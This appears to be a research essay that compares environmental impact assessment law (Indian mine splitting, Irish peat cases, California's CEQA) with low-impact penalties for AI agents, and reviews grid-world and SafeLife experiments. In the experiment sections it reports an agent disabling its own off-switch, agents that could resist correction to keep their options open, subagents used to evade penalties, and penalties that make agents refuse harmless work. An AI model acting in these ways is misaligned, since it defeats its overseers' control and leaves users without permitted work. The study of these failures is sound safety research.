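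Pande and Sudarshan (2019), in *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process*, used a government register of mining leases to count how many new leases of each size the authorities granted each year. Between 2006 and 2007, the number of new leases of up to five hectares rose by 242, while the number of 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73 and the numbers for larger mines stayed broadly steady. If the reform had no influence on size, the number of leases just below five hectares should have changed in much the same way as the others.

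The timing and the position of the change make it hard to explain by general growth in mining. Pande and Sudarshan treat the result as descriptive, however, because they had no comparable group of mines that the reform did not affect. They suggest that companies divided mines of around 15 hectares into three. How much of the increase this explains depends on what happened to the 73 missing mines:

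| What happened to each missing mine | Small leases explained | Small leases unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The company divided it into three | 219 | 23 |
| The company divided it into two | 146 | 96 |
| The company built one smaller mine | 73 | 169 |

Dividing a mine on paper is avoidance, because the same land gets dug up without an assessment. Building a smaller mine is an ordinary response to a rule, and may be what the government wanted. New companies may also have entered the market with small mines because these had become cheaper to open relative to larger ones. All three would produce a cluster of mines just below five hectares. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know who held each lease, whether the leases adjoined one another, and how large a mine the company originally planned.

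*Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants* (Balietti, Page and colleagues, 2018) analysed leases from 2000 to 2013 and also found a cluster just below five hectares. Districts with a higher share of these small mines lost significantly more forest per hectare leased. These districts may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that small mines are more destructive, but it is evidence that companies did not respond to the rule by doing less damage.

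Pande and Sudarshan also found that mines applying for clearance after the reform were 19 percentage points more likely to clear land illegally before getting permission, though they could not attribute this to the reform itself. A costly assessment can therefore lead some developers to stay below the threshold and others to start before the assessment is finished. Designers of an AI specification would need to guard against both, for example by making it technically impossible for the system to act until the verifier has finished.

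### What anti-splitting rules achieved

Ireland lowered its thresholds for compulsory assessment of peat extraction and new forests after the 1999 judgment, according to a summary of the 2001 regulations by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. But Green News' *Commission tackles Ireland on peat extraction problems* (2019) reported new action against Ireland for failing to ensure that peat extraction was properly assessed. The European Commission has since taken the country back to court over the same directive.

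The CJEU was still dealing with Irish peat cutting in 2026, this time in protected nature sites. In a non-binding opinion in *European Commission v Ireland* (2026), the court's adviser considered claims that Ireland had not done enough to stop the cutting or to enforce the assessment rules. The 27 years of disputes suggest that a good legal test is not enough if the government responsible for enforcing it is reluctant or lacks the staff.

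According to Spencer Fane's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Timely Reissues Nationwide Permits*, the Corps's 2026 conditions make clear that developers cannot add together the acreage limits of several nationwide permits for the same project. This closes a loophole at a single site, but each distant pipeline crossing still counts as its own project, so the change does not limit the total acreage for a pipeline.

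India's 2012 ruling went further by ending the exemption for small mines, which removed the reason to stay below five hectares. The drawback is the cost of assessing every small project. Ireland raised this objection in 1999, arguing that an assessment would cost more than a small turf-cutter could earn from the bog. The EU court's test allows a compromise, since a government can exempt small projects as long as their combined effect stays insignificant. But officials would have to record what they exempt, as PBL proposed for Dutch nitrogen.

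## The cost of a broad effects clause in California

Assessing every small project would leave developers no reason to split large ones, but it would also hold up many harmless projects. California has the best evidence of this problem, because its environmental law makes it unusually easy for opponents to demand a full study. They have used it against student housing on the grounds that students are noisy. For years, the state's way of measuring traffic also counted against dense housing, even though its residents would have driven less.

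### A stricter law than the federal one

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) dates from 1970 and follows the federal Act closely. One important difference is that it includes a duty to reduce harm. A 1976 amendment, with no parallel in the federal statute, directed agencies not to approve projects if feasible alternatives or mitigation were available (Environmental Law Reporter, *CEQA's Substantive Mandate Clouded by Appellate Court*, 1978). An agency that has required all feasible mitigation may still approve a harmful project for its "overriding" benefits, such as jobs or affordable housing (Hernandez, *In the Name of the Environment Part III*, 2023). The California Act is therefore stricter than the federal one but weaker than a low-impact clause.

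The other difference is when an agency must write a full report. According to CEB's *NEPA vs CEQA Chart* (2025), California requires one if substantial evidence supports a "fair argument" that the project may have a significant impact. The agency must write the report even if there is contrary evidence. In *Georgetown Preservation Society v. County of El Dorado* (2019), the court added that judges should not defer to an agency that decides against a full report.

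Suppose the threshold for a significant effect is 0.5 degrees of river warming. Nine hydrologists expect the cooling plant to warm the river by 0.2 degrees, and a tenth predicts 0.6 using a credible method. A federal agency could probably rely on the nine, but a Californian agency would have to write a full environmental impact report, because one credible prediction above the threshold is enough to require it. The verifier in a guaranteed-safe AI design would apply an equally cautious standard.

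This caution is reasonable when the law covers a few serious effects, but it becomes expensive when the list is open-ended. Suppose a project is harmless, and for each kind of effect there is a 5 percent chance that an opponent can find credible evidence of harm. If the law covers n kinds of effect and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one objection succeeds is

**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

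which is 23 percent for five kinds of effect, 64 percent for 20 and 99 percent for 100. Legal Planet's *Reforming CEQA, part 2* (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic. Opponents who want to delay a project until it fails do best when they can keep finding new effects, alternatives or levels of impact for the agency to study.

The fair-argument test also nearly made the Act's exemptions useless. State rules exempt types of project that normally do no significant harm, unless "unusual circumstances" make such harm reasonably possible. An appeals court reasoned that a possible significant effect was itself an unusual circumstance. Under that reading, an exemption would have helped only projects so clearly harmless that they did not need one. The California Supreme Court rejected the reading in 2015.

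### Students as an environmental effect

In 2021 a judge ordered the University of California, Berkeley, to freeze its enrolment after a neighbourhood group argued that the university had not properly assessed the effects of its growth. On March 3, 2022, the state supreme court refused to suspend the order, putting up to about 3,000 places at risk. Eleven days later, a new law removed enrolment from the Act's definition of a project.

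A second dispute concerned a plan to build housing at People's Park, near the campus, with 1,113 beds for students and 125 for poorer or formerly homeless people. The university had already written a full report, which covered noise from construction and traffic. Opponents said it should also have covered noise from parties and from students walking home late at night. *Make UC a Good Neighbor v. Regents of University of California* (Guerrero, 2024) describes how the case went through the courts.

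The opponents' noise expert predicted that noise from the students would exceed the report's threshold and said that no effective mitigation existed. The trial judge dismissed this as speculation. An appeals court disagreed in February 2023, and its reading of the Act is hard to fault. The Act lists noise as part of the environment, and loud student parties had broken the city's noise rules for years, so it was reasonably possible that thousands more students would make the problem worse.

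That September, the legislature declared that noise made by residents and their guests is not a significant effect of a residential project. On June 6, 2024, the state supreme court applied the new law to both the housing and the university's long-range development plan, and ruled for the university. The court left open whether noise from a stadium or an entertainment venue in such a plan could still be a significant effect.

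The legislature's main argument was that local nuisance rules already deal with noisy neighbours. This is a sensible reason to leave an effect out of a general clause if the other rules work, but the opponents' evidence included a long record of complaints and failed attempts to reduce the noise. The better argument is that a separate process sets enrolment each year, so many of the students would have come to Berkeley whether or not the university built the housing. Compared with a baseline in which those students rent rooms elsewhere in town, the project would mostly have moved the noise from one street to another.

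An AI system would have the same difficulty if its clause counted every change to its surroundings as a separate effect. Suppose it schedules deliveries for a shop and moves a van from one road to another, which makes the second road noisier and the first quieter. A clause that checked each road separately would block the change, even if total noise barely changed.

### Delay at junctions and distance driven

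California's old traffic measure, *level of service*, rated a junction by how freely cars could pass through it. Streetsblog USA's *California Has Officially Ditched Car-Centric Level of Service* (2014) reports that a project counted as bad if it lowered this rating, whatever its other benefits. This made building in a busy town centre look harmful, because a few extra cars can cause long delays at a nearly full junction.

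Suppose a developer could build the same number of homes in either of two places:

| | Flats in the centre | Houses at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Car trips per home per day | 3 | 8 |
| Miles per trip | 4 | 12 |
| Miles driven per home per day | 12 | 96 |
| Added delay at the worst junction | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

With a limit of five seconds, the houses pass and the flats fail, although people in the houses drive eight times as far. Changing the limit does not help. A limit of one second rejects both projects, and a limit of 15 seconds allows both. No limit on delay would allow the flats and reject the houses, because that would require a value of ε for which

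**12 ≤ ε < 2**

If the measure is miles driven per home, any limit from 12 up to just below 96 gives the right answer. The fault was therefore in the distance measure d, which ranked the projects in the wrong order. This error is more serious than a badly chosen ε, because designers who see a clause blocking useful work will probably try loosening the limit first, which here would only have let more harmful projects through.

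The duty to mitigate made matters worse, because a common way to reduce delay at a junction is to add road space. According to *California Modernizes Transportation Impacts Analysis Under CEQA*, the emphasis on road capacity attracts more drivers in the long run, which increases pollution and eventually brings the congestion back. Typical project reviews ignored this, so developers could satisfy the law by paying for something that damaged the environment. An AI system that revised its policies until they met a badly chosen measure could likewise satisfy its specification while causing harm.

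In 2013 the legislature called for a new measure better suited to the state's aims of cutting greenhouse gases and traffic pollution, according to Caltrans' *SB 743 at 10*. The state planning office chose *vehicle miles travelled*, the amount of driving a project adds. Under the new rule, a project's effect on car delay "shall not constitute a significant environmental impact", as quoted in Planetizen's *A New Day for the California Environmental Quality Act* (2019). Development within half a mile of frequent public transport is also presumed to have no significant traffic impact. The change took full effect on July 1, 2020, according to ABAG's *SB 743 (LOS to VMT Transition) Program Overview*.

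Hernandez objects that the new measure counts a mile in an electric car the same as a mile in a petrol car. She also estimates that mitigation adds $50,000 or more to the cost of a new home away from public transport, and says this falls mainly on people who cannot afford to live in the centre. Her point about electric cars is good if the purpose is to reduce emissions. Distance was a reasonable proxy for emissions when nearly every car burned petrol, but it becomes less accurate as fewer cars do. A designer who picks a convenient measure for an AI system would likewise need to check from time to time that it still tracks the harm.

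### How many homes opponents challenge

The two sides in California give vastly different figures for how much housing the Act prevents. Hernandez, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, worked with the firm's staff to examine all 514 lawsuits filed under the Act from 2019 to 2021. She acknowledges that she and others often profit from the law's costs. The Center for Jobs and the Economy, a business-backed group, published her results for 2020 as *Anti-Housing CEQA Lawsuits Filed in 2020*.

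On the other side, the Rose Foundation, an environmental group, commissioned a housing consultancy to write *CEQA by the Numbers* (2023). University researchers wrote a third study, *Examining Entitlement in California to Inform Policy and Process* (O'Neill-Hutson, Biber and colleagues, 2022). The state's Air Resources Board paid for it, and grants from two foundations supported much of the data collection.

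| Study | Coverage | Homes challenged in court |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez | Whole state, 2020 | About 48,000, or just under half of a year's production |
| Rose Foundation | Whole state, 2019 | Less than 10% of that year's production |
| O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues | 20 cities and counties, 2014–2017 | About 6.9% of approved homes |

Some of the gap comes from what each study divides by. Hernandez compares homes challenged in one year with homes built in a typical year, about 110,000, but a large project can take decades to build. A single lawsuit against a new town of 20,000 homes would add 18 percentage points to her figure, even if the developer planned to build only 1,000 a year. A few large cases can make one year look very different from the next. In her data, just seven of the 514 lawsuits challenged plans for more than a million homes.

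The share of approved homes is a better measure of how often approved housing is challenged in court. O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues also found lawsuits against fewer than 3 percent of approved projects with five or more homes, so the challenged projects were more than twice the average size. According to Holland & Knight (2022), Hernandez objects that this count includes *by-right* projects, which officials must approve if they meet the local rules. Including them does lower the rate, but even if half of the projects had been by-right and none of those had gone to court, the rate for the others would still be below 6 percent.

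The studies also seem to disagree about which housing people sue over. Hernandez finds that lawsuits most often target housing in existing communities. The Rose Foundation's press release, reprinted by Davis Vanguard as *Group Believes Lawsuits Under CEQA Affect Only a Small Fraction of Projects*, reports that most of the challenged homes are on undeveloped land in remote areas. Both could be true, because Hernandez counts lawsuits while the Rose Foundation counts homes, and a remote subdivision usually has many more homes than an urban apartment building.

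None of these counts measures how many projects developers dropped or shrank because they feared a lawsuit. According to Hernandez, even a weak case can stop construction without a court order, because lenders and investors usually refuse to fund a project while a lawsuit is pending. For a small filing fee, opponents can typically delay a project by 18 to 24 months, or by four to five years if the case goes to appeal. With a 3 percent chance of a lawsuit and a delay of four and a half years, the expected delay is only about seven weeks per project. But opponents choose which projects to challenge, and the delay can force developers to abandon them.

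The California Environmental Quality Act can therefore have a large effect on housing despite a low rate of lawsuits, just as the Endangered Species Act's test can be strict despite the near absence of jeopardy findings. But the low rate does not prove such an effect. O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues mainly blame local zoning and approval procedures. They found that median approval times for similar housing in neighbouring cities could differ by more than 20 months, even when the projects went through the same kind of environmental review. The California Environmental Quality Act is probably a secondary cause of the state's housing shortage.

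The lawsuits also have benefits that a count of blocked homes leaves out. The Rose Foundation credits them with forcing officials to disclose how two large developments would affect Lake Tahoe's water, and with sending back plans for housing in wildfire-prone areas.

### Exemptions by category

Replacing the traffic measure took almost seven years, but the legislature exempted student enrolment only eleven days after the supreme court's refusal, and residents' noise less than seven months after the appeals court's ruling. A legislature under pressure will therefore usually prefer an exemption to a better measure. The legislature had already given similar treatment to parking and the appearance of some buildings near public transport. LAist lists other exemptions for particular kinds of housing, including affordable homes on church land, while broader reforms kept failing. Miller Starr Regalia's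 *CEQA Identified by Assembly Select Committee Report as Among Obstacles to Permitting* (2025) notes that the governor suspended the Act for rebuilding after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025.

The largest exemptions came on June 30, 2025, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. AB 130 exempts most urban housing on sites of up to 20 acres if it complies with local plans and avoids sensitive land. SB 131 exempts other kinds of projects, including day-care centres, rural health clinics, food banks and advanced factories on industrial land. If a housing project misses an exemption because of a single condition, SB 131 requires the agency to study only the effects that result from that condition.

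The noise law removed one effect from the review of residential projects, so an agency must still study whether new flats would pollute a stream. The 2025 laws remove every effect of exempt projects from review, including effects nobody has thought of yet. A factory that used a new and poorly understood chemical could qualify for an exemption because of its type and location, although such a project is one of the best reasons to have a general clause.

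AI developers would face the same choice. Researchers have already seen impact penalties make simulated agents too passive to do their tasks, and a company whose system kept refusing harmless work would want a quick fix. It could exempt all programming tasks, which would be simple but would leave some of the system's most powerful actions without protection against effects the specification doesn't list. Or it could exempt a specific effect, such as the creation of temporary files, and keep the rest of the clause in force.

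Another remedy is to limit how long objections can take. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 45, which the state's Chamber of Commerce sponsored. It would have limited reviews to 365 business days and lawsuits to 270 calendar days for "essential" projects such as housing, water and transit. Supporters spent $41 million and opponents $30 million, according to *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026). With about 76 percent of votes counted, 55.7 percent opposed it.

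One advantage of a deadline is that nobody has to decide in advance which effects matter. But a deadline can lead to careless reviews, as the 30-day limit for reviewing BP's plan for the Macondo well suggests. CEB calls California's existing one-year limit for full reports ineffectual.

Legal Planet proposes a closed list of effects instead, with binding thresholds, and only a state agency could update them. It accepts that such a list would miss some new harms. Its *Reforming CEQA Part 1* (2026) gives climate change as an example of a harm that a general review could cover before legislators passed specific laws on it. The protection lost with a closed list would depend on how quickly the agency added new effects. An AI system that acts thousands of times a day could do a lot of damage while its developers were still discussing an addition.

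## Low-impact penalties tested on AI agents

Unlike the closed list of effects that Legal Planet proposed for California, the millions or billions of variables in the proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein are meant to catch harms that nobody has named. One version of their penalty is

**R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|**

where X means that the AI is on, ¬X that it never came on, and V is one possible combination of values for all the variables. The AI estimates both probabilities for every combination, and R is the largest difference.

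This version can miss a large impact that is spread across many possible outcomes. Suppose the world would end up in one of a million equally likely combinations without the AI, and in one of a different million with it. The AI has changed the whole future, but no combination's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say other versions could work.

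They ran no experiments. The researchers who did run experiments mostly replaced the long list with a measure of what the agent itself could still do. A program can calculate this measure in a small simulated world.

### Three measures of lost options

The early tests used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Designers multiply the measured impact d by a weight and subtract the result from the reward.

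Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined d as

**d = average over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(a, s), 0)**

Here a is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline state, and reach(a, s) measures how easily the agent can get from a to s. In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. If every state is reachable from the baseline, d is the share of states that the agent has made unreachable.

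A cruder measure checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* improves on this, but less than it might seem. Suppose a room holds ten vases, each intact or broken. Each vase that the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so after n vases

**d = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ**

which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The tenth vase adds only about a five-hundredth of what the first did. Earlier damage makes later damage cheap, as it did for the caribou forest in British Columbia.

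*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of randomly generated goals and used

**d = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)**

where Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking the action, or after doing nothing for one step. The idea is that abilities are linked. A factory robot that breaks a machine becomes worse at many goals, probably including the one its designers really had in mind. In one small test world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

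This formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to be shut down can gain a lot of ability by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that gain.

The third measure is a bonus for keeping future tasks possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, used a formula that, in a world without chance events, comes down to

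**bonus = average over future tasks i of min(Vᵢ(a), Vᵢ(b))**

where Vᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do task i from the actual state, and Vᵢ(b) how well it could do it from the baseline state. Without the minimum, the agent could earn more by preventing changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. They define it as a case where an agent with no task at all could earn more than it would by following the baseline. The minimum rules this out, because the bonus can never exceed Vᵢ(b), and following the baseline already earns exactly that.

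### Results in grid worlds

Turner and colleagues compared penalties in five grid worlds, small boards where the agent moves one square at a time. They gave the agent 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 for a side effect, but the agent's own reward did not include this deduction.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | failed | passed | passed |
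| Bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed |
| Disabling the agent's own off-switch | failed | failed | passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt | passed | failed | passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to relative reachability, which here used a baseline of inaction from the start and counted only losses. Attainable utility preservation also failed the vase test with that baseline, and it failed the off-switch test when it counted only losses. The researchers expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the design choices they made for attainable utility preservation. The details of the baseline therefore mattered more than the choice between states and goals.

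The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled its off-switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. A real system will have an imperfect model, so the second result may be more relevant.

A penalty with a badly chosen baseline can be worse than no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8. An agent with a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as its baseline scored 0, because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Environmental assessors usually avoid this mistake by comparing a project with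 what would happen without it, including what other people would do.

In the vase world, the agent scored 0.98 without a penalty. With several penalties that used inaction from the start as the baseline, it scored 0 because it put the rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevented both this behaviour and the interference with the sushi.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a way to protect the rescued vase while preserving the agent's reason to close a door behind itself. Designers would map causes and effects, forbid the agent to undo the effects of completing the task, and let it undo the steps it took along the way. This requires the task to have a clear end, which continuous jobs such as running a cooling pump do not have.

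The future-tasks experiments tested whether the method still works when exact calculation becomes too expensive. The figures are average side effects per attempt:

| Grid world | No bonus | Bonus for reversibility | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
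| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus rewards the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. It stops working when the task requires an irreversible step, such as moving a box or collecting a coin. After that step the agent has no bonus left to lose, so it does further damage whenever that is convenient. Consultants used the same "scorched earth reasoning" in the British Columbia assessments.

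The exact method avoided every side effect but could not handle even three boxes. The approximation could handle three boxes but did not avoid about a third of the side effects.

### SafeLife

Most early work used worlds small enough for an agent to keep a table of values for every state, as *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out. Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder benchmark, SafeLife, on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

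A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, reported the first results for attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. Because SafeLife has billions of states, they used a single extra goal. A neural network generated this goal by compressing views of the world into one number. They measured side effects as damage to patterns of green cells irrelevant to the task, compared with how those patterns would have developed without the agent.

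| Task | Side effects, compared with an unpenalised agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells at risk | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells. The penalty also reduced reward only slightly, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must always reduce performance. The size of the benefit is less certain, because in a separate set of runs on the easy levels, the penalised agent caused just over half the side effects of an unpenalised one instead of 28 percent. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents in the four tasks on their training levels, and side effects tended to rise when the agents trained on more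 levels.

A simple penalty on every changed cell did better on side effects in the three tasks without random new cells. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually wandered about and earned no reward, because the penalty counted all changes from the starting state, including those the agent had not caused.

### When the agent does nothing

In SafeLife, the standard penalty weight was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

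The 2019 grid worlds have an exact point at which this happens. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any goal, so every Qᵢ(action) is zero and d is 1. The agent's net reward for finishing is therefore

**1 − weight**

and with a weight above 1 it never finishes. The formula treats completing the task as the largest possible loss of options.

In the grid worlds, designers could start with a heavy penalty weight and lower it until the agent did something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this would be safe for a powerful AI, because designers might lower the weight a million times without any effect and then go from inaction to dangerous behaviour in one step. There may be no safe weight at all, since even the news that the AI had acted could influence economic policy or later AI research, and every useful action might therefore count as a large impact.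 The grid-world experiments cannot settle whether the method is safe for a powerful AI, because their designers could try weights that were too low without risking anything.

Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as an agent's predictions improve. In a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any movement leads to a different future. An agent that could foresee this in detail would face a heavy penalty for walking across a room. They recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, instead of two specific futures. The agent's walk may lead to different weather, but it hardly changes the chance of a storm.

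### A penalty for a language-model agent

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, adapts attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Five weaker language models score each available action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action. After each step the weight changes by the rule

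**new weight = old weight + η × (loss − α)**

where the loss is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it did not, α is the violation rate the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 5 percent, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, so the weight is stable when one step in 20 is a violation.

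The main test for this comparison used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which people have labelled 13 kinds of unethical action. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
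| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing reward. The method also kept violations close to the chosen rates in a test on software tasks. Designers can set the violation rate directly, which is an advance on choosing a weight by trial and error.

However, the method is weaker as a catch-all because the weight rises only after someone records a violation, and the game's violations came from a fixed list of categories. A harm outside those categories would not change the weight. The paper also acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate does not suit very rare catastrophes. In an event like the Macondo blowout, the weight would rise only after the oil had leaked.

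### The baseline, the measure and the purpose

Lindner and colleagues regard all three of the designer's choices as unsolved. Besides the problems with the weight described above, the baseline can hide side effects when inaction is dangerous. In an example from the relative reachability paper, an agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The penalty compares the agent's actions with that crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

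An impact penalty can fail because it measures the wrong thing. In one example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases ten kilograms of oxygen and another releases one kilogram of poison, the AI prefers the poison. Changing the penalty's weight can shut the plant down but can't make the AI choose the harmless reaction. California's traffic measure had the same fault. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a more extreme example, in which an AI calculates that its actions will slightly shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

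Researchers also lacked a definition of what a good penalty should achieve. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, proposed one. An agent works for t steps without knowing its designers' true goal, then learns the goal and pursues it as well as it still can. Its score is

**score = reward under the true goal before step t + best reward still possible from step t**

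averaged over all the goals the designers might have. They proved that the best strategy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue many different goals later, which is roughly what attainable utility preservation does.

Turner and colleagues then tested that penalty in two of the grid worlds with 1,000 random goals, each revealed at step 10. The penalised agent scored higher than an unpenalised one for 78 percent of the goals in the crate world, but for only 49 percent in the world with the person. The researchers could not explain the difference. In both worlds the penalised agent did far better on the designers' actual goal, which included avoiding the side effect. Preserving the ability to pursue random goals is therefore an unreliable substitute for knowing which harms matter.

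The criterion also measures what the agent can still do, which may differ from what people need. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to keep its own options open might resist correction.

### Effects and agents that the tests left out

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose a side effect in advance and scored the agent on it. The vase, the person and the green cells were part of the simulated world, and the agent could observe them. Like an audit that checks only listed predictions, such a test cannot measure damage to something its designers left out.

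The formulas have the same limitation. In the cooling example, a cold river and a warm one are the same state in the world model, and pumping water does not stop the machine from returning to any earlier temperature. So with the simplest version of reach, the relative reachability penalty is zero even if all the fish die.

Attainable utility preservation might do slightly better if the agent learned its abilities from experience, because a very warm river would make the agent worse at cooling. But the fish don't affect its ability to achieve any goal defined by the machine's temperature. Turner and colleagues gave a similar warning about SafeLife, that an agent might have distant effects that don't show up in its estimated abilities, and left the problem to future work.

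Each reinforcement-learning experiment also trained one agent at a time, and the people in the grid worlds followed fixed routines. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Their proposal for getting useful work out of such systems depends on this. In their example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that will deflect an asteroid, and each assumes that the other is off. A laser with only one correct coordinate misses, so each AI calculates that its own impact is low, but with both coordinates the laser saves the Earth. Two AIs could do something terrible in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch for one problem, not a general solution.

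Relative reachability would make the accumulation problem worse. If ten agents each broke one of the ten vases in turn, the last agent's penalty would be about a five-hundredth of the first's. Attainable utility preservation avoids this drop by scaling each loss against the ability that remains. But that remaining ability is a shrinking baseline, as in the caribou example, where every project passed.

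An agent could also create the other agents itself. Naiff and Goel summarise earlier work on agents that build a *subagent*, a second system whose actions do not count as the agent's own. A penalty on losing abilities still works, but an agent can avoid a penalty on gaining them by letting the subagent gain them. This is a problem for attainable utility preservation, which needed to count gains to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch. A limit would have to treat a subagent's effects as the agent's own, much as Ireland's forestry threshold counted neighbouring land planted by the same applicant.

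## A worked low-impact clause for an AI specification

Suppose 1,000 farms pump irrigation water from the same aquifer, a layer of water-bearing rock. Each farm has an AI controller that decides when and how much to pump, and a verifier has proved that every controller satisfies a low-impact clause. Winter rain raises the water table by 0.3 metres, so the aquifer tolerates an equal fall each year. Each controller may lower the water table by up to 1 millimetre a year, and the effects add up. The effect on the aquifer depends on how the designers wrote the clause.

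### Four versions of the clause

The first version limits each controller to 1 millimetre. All 1,000 proofs succeed, and each year the water table falls by

**1,000 × 1 mm = 1 m**

which is more than three times what the aquifer tolerates. The proofs are correct, but none of them covers the total, much as the US half-acre limit at each pipeline crossing does not cover the pipeline.

The second version keeps this limit but, like the Dutch nitrogen rules, adds a minimum value, so changes below 1 millimetre are not recorded. If every controller lowers the water table by 0.9 millimetres, the aquifer falls by 0.9 metres while the recorded total is zero. Under the first version, somebody could at least have found the total fall later by adding up the records.

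The third version instead has a cut-off that excludes effects more than two kilometres from each well, which leaves only a fifth of a well's effect to be counted. A controller that lowers the water table by 1 millimetre is then recorded as lowering it by 0.2 millimetres, and the recorded total for all 1,000 controllers is 0.2 metres. That total looks safe even to someone who adds up the effects, so a cut-off can make a cumulative limit ineffective as well as an individual one.

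The fourth version is an effect budget:

**e₁ + e₂ + … + e₁₀₀₀ ≤ 0.3 m**

where each e is one controller's full effect, without rounding or a cut-off. The simplest way to keep to the budget is to give every controller an equal share of 0.3 millimetres.

| Clause | Effect of each controller | Recorded total | Actual fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per controller | 1 mm | 1 m, if anyone adds it up | 1 m |
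| Limit with a minimum value | 0.9 mm | 0 | 0.9 m |
| Limit with a distance cut-off | 1 mm | 0.2 m | 1 m |
| Shared budget | 0.3 mm | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |

The budget has to limit the total fall in the water table, not just each controller's share. If the rule were 0.3 millimetres per controller, a farmer could install three controllers and receive three shares. With 3,000 controllers, the water table would fall by 0.9 metres. Designers also have to count the pumps that no verifier has checked. If 200 ordinary pumps each lower the water table by 1 millimetre, only 0.1 metres of the budget is left, and each controller's share drops to 0.1 millimetres.

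Equal shares suit verification because each proof concerns only one controller, and the limit on the total follows by addition. But they can leave available water unused. If 400 fields lie fallow, the other 600 could safely use 0.5 millimetres each, but their controllers are still held to the smaller share. The alternative is a shared account from which each controller reserves water before it pumps. This leaves less water unused, but every proof then relies on the account being correct.

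### A pumping budget in Kansas

Several fields use shared budgets. US water law can limit the total amount of a pollutant that enters a river, and data scientists use a "privacy budget" to limit how much a series of statistical queries reveals about any one person. A Kansas scheme is especially close to the example because it also involves farmers who share an aquifer.

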